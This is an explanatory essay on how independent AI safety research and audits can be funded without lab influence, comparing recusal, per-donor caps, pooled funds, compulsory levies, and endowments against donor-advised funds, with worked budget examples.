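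Suppose a program officer's husband works at Anthropic and a critic of Anthropic applies to renew a grant. Under Coefficient Giving's conflict-of-interest policy, a colleague could take over the application, which would protect the critic from the officer's divided loyalty. It wouldn't protect her from the donors' interests, because the policy's public summary covers staff and has no rule about donors' holdings. Recusal also works worst in small communities, because it depends partly on whether reasonable alternative reviewers are available. If everyone who understands a subject has friends at the labs, Coefficient Giving may have to settle for disclosing the conflict.

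A publication can use recusal too. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, but Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* gives funders no part in choosing or reviewing stories. Staff can't own individual stocks in the companies they cover, and a reporter whose spouse works at an AI company can't cover that company directly. Unlike Coefficient Giving's grant staff, reporters don't have to disclose friendships.

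A cap on each donor's share of the budget gives a group time to recover if a donor leaves. Suppose a group has a year's expenses in reserve and can't replace a lost donor. The reserve would cover the gap for five years if that donor had supplied 20% of the group's income, but only 15 months if the donor had supplied 80%.

Five donors who each give 20% would satisfy such a cap, even if they all worked at Anthropic and had the same friends. A sensible cap would therefore count everyone whose wealth comes from one lab as a single donor. To accept $1 million from Anthropic's shareholders under a 20% cap, a group would then need $4 million from other people, and a new group may not have that much in total. It could start with a looser limit and tighten it on a published schedule.

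**Pooled funds.** When labs pay into a common fund and outsiders pick the grantees, no lab can easily punish one researcher. The AI Safety Fund began this way, though even then its advisory committee included experts from AI companies, as well as outside experts and people with grantmaking experience, according to AI Singapore's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2024). The companies' association took over when the outside administrator closed, so designers of future funds should name a backup administrator from the start.

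The Alignment Project has a stronger design. UK AISI received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and UK AISI then funded 60. Under the first round's rules, the final panel was independent of the research sponsors who had helped applicants improve their proposals. But each funder can score applications by its own criteria, so a lab could mark down a project it finds awkward. UK AISI could publish those scores or stop letting companies use their own criteria.

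OpenAI's contribution suggests a better rule, that companies give only after reviewers have ranked the proposals. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes OpenAI's $7.5 million as paying for more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted. A company that gives this way can affect how many proposals get money but not their ranking. It could still decide whether to give again after seeing what the grantees publish. Its departure would hurt, but the loss would be spread across dozens of projects instead of falling only on the one it objected to.

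Tech Policy Press published a plan for frontier companies to pool money for outside assessments in the same way, through an AI Assessment Fund. As an example of what goes wrong when companies pay their assessors directly, the plan cites Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after auditors who depended on its fees had approved its accounts.

Companies couldn't withdraw from a **compulsory levy** as they can from a voluntary pool. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) sets out a scheme in which companies that develop, deploy or apply AI tools would pay for outside checks without choosing the evaluator or influencing the result. A separate administrator would collect and spend the money. A publicly accountable body would approve the budget and fees, and independent auditors would examine the accounts every year. ControlAI,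 a campaign group, has suggested charging AI companies fees to fund an American regulator.

Both proposals use the US Food and Drug Administration as a model. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards its reviews of their trials. But they still pay for most trials of their own new drugs, and much of the bias in drug research arose under that arrangement. The verification scheme also borrows from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American public companies but lets those companies pick their own auditors. A levy that also stopped labs from choosing their evaluators would therefore go further than either precedent.

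A levy needn't be large for the labs. At 0.1%, a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue would pay $50 million a year, several times what the AI Safety Fund has had in total. The bigger difficulty is political, because a legislature has to pass the levy, and a government that wants its national companies to win could appoint timid people to spend it. Congress renews the drug fees every five years after officials negotiate with the industry, which gives the companies a regular chance to ask for something in return.

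### One gift of $100 million

An example makes endowments and share sales easier to judge. Suppose a founder gives $100 million of her lab's shares to a donor-advised fund, and the charity that runs the fund keeps the shares at her request. On her recommendation, the charity gives $4 million a year to a group that audits her lab. That is half of the group's budget.

Suppose she instead gives the same shares to a new endowment. The endowment sells them at once, invests the proceeds broadly with no large stake in AI, and spends 4% a year. Nobody on its board has ties to her or the lab. The board also gives the auditors $4 million a year.

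The auditors then report that the lab has released a model whose safeguards don't work, and the lab's shares fall by 10%.

| After the report | Donor-advised fund | Endowment |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the gift | $90 million | Still about $100 million |
| What the founder can do | Recommend a different recipient, without giving a reason | Withhold future gifts and complain to the board |
| Who formally decides on renewal | The charity, which will usually follow her advice | The outside board |
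| What the lab can do | Refuse access next time | Refuse access next time |

The founder can't get her money back in either case, but with the donor-advised fund she can still send it elsewhere. If she does, the auditors lose $4 million a year, and a reserve of six months' expenses would cover the gap for one year. The fall in the shares would cost them only $400,000 if the fund cut its grants in line with its assets. Outsiders might not know that she had advised the grant, because donor-advised funds don't have to name the donor behind each grant.

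Selling the shares would therefore solve only the smaller problem, the budget's exposure to the market. Even if the charity sold everything on the first day, the founder could still redirect the proceeds after the report. Shares worth $100 million at Anthropic's opening price in November 2026 were worth about $74 million five days later. But a charity that had somehow sold at October's private price would have missed a rise of about 40% by the listing. A group that insists on an early sale may also have to wait until employees are free to sell or give away their shares.

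The endowment's main advantage is that the founder doesn't decide on renewal. She still has influence at the start, when she writes its purpose and perhaps chooses its first board. If the purpose is "technical research that helps companies deploy AI safely", the board could decide that an audit doesn't qualify without mentioning the auditors' report. Board members might also hope for a second $100 million. To guard against this, an outside body could appoint the first members, who would then choose their own successors, and the purpose could explicitly include making the case against releasing a model. The board could still drop the auditors for good or bad reasons, so the auditors would also want a multi-year grant that it can't cancel because of a finding.

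Because the endowment is meant to be permanent, it spends only $4 million a year. The founder could have spent $20 million a year for five years through the donor-advised fund. People who expect dangerous AI systems within a few years would regard that as a poor trade. An endowment can also be set up to run out. If its investments earned 5% a year and it closed after ten years, it could spend about $13 million a year. That design is closer to BP's fixed commitment in the Gulf of Mexico than to a university endowment, and it is probably better for AI safety.

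### Different research needs different terms

How much separation a project needs from a lab depends mostly on whether someone with no ties to the lab could check the work. Audits need the most separation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes audits that rely on deep, secure access to information the lab keeps private, so readers have to trust the auditor. An auditor should therefore take no money from the audited lab or its shareholders unless an outside body chooses the auditor and the funding is guaranteed for years. AI Now's approach is closer to right here than the middle position. A levy would be the best way to fund audits, but until one exists, auditors will probably have to rely on foundations and governments, and stay smaller than they would like.

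Tests of public models need less protection. If a group funded by a lab shareholder reports that a public model resists jailbreaks, a rival group can try to break it the next day. Disclosure, a written right to publish and a cap on linked donors should be enough for most of this work. Kumar imagines lab-funded studies finding that chatbots don't make teenagers depressed, or that models can't help anyone make bioweapons. He would want disinterested researchers to confirm these findings, and they usually could if the models were public.

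Mathematical theory needs the least separation from its funders, because anyone with the training can check a proof, whoever paid for it. Kumar jokes about a reader who finds an argument sound but can't accept its conclusion because the author has a grant from Anthropic. He adds that funding can still determine which questions philosophers ask, and the same must be true of mathematicians. No rule about a single grant would fix that, so the field needs several funders who want different things, including at least one willing to pay for mathematics that might show that a popular training method is hopeless.

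OpenAI argues that outsiders are well placed to do conceptual and theoretical work because labs have no particular advantage in it. This view is reasonable, but it also suits the labs, since theory is unlikely to embarrass them in the near term. Donors with no lab wealth could leave theory to lab-linked funders and pay for audits first. Suppose a field has $30 million a year from these unconnected donors and $70 million in lab-linked money, and its audits cost $25 million. If every project draws on both sources in proportion, 70% of the money for audits comes from people with a stake in the labs. If the unconnected donors pay for the audits first, none of it does, and they still have $5 million for research on liability or on when to stop a training run, which shareholders have less reason to support.
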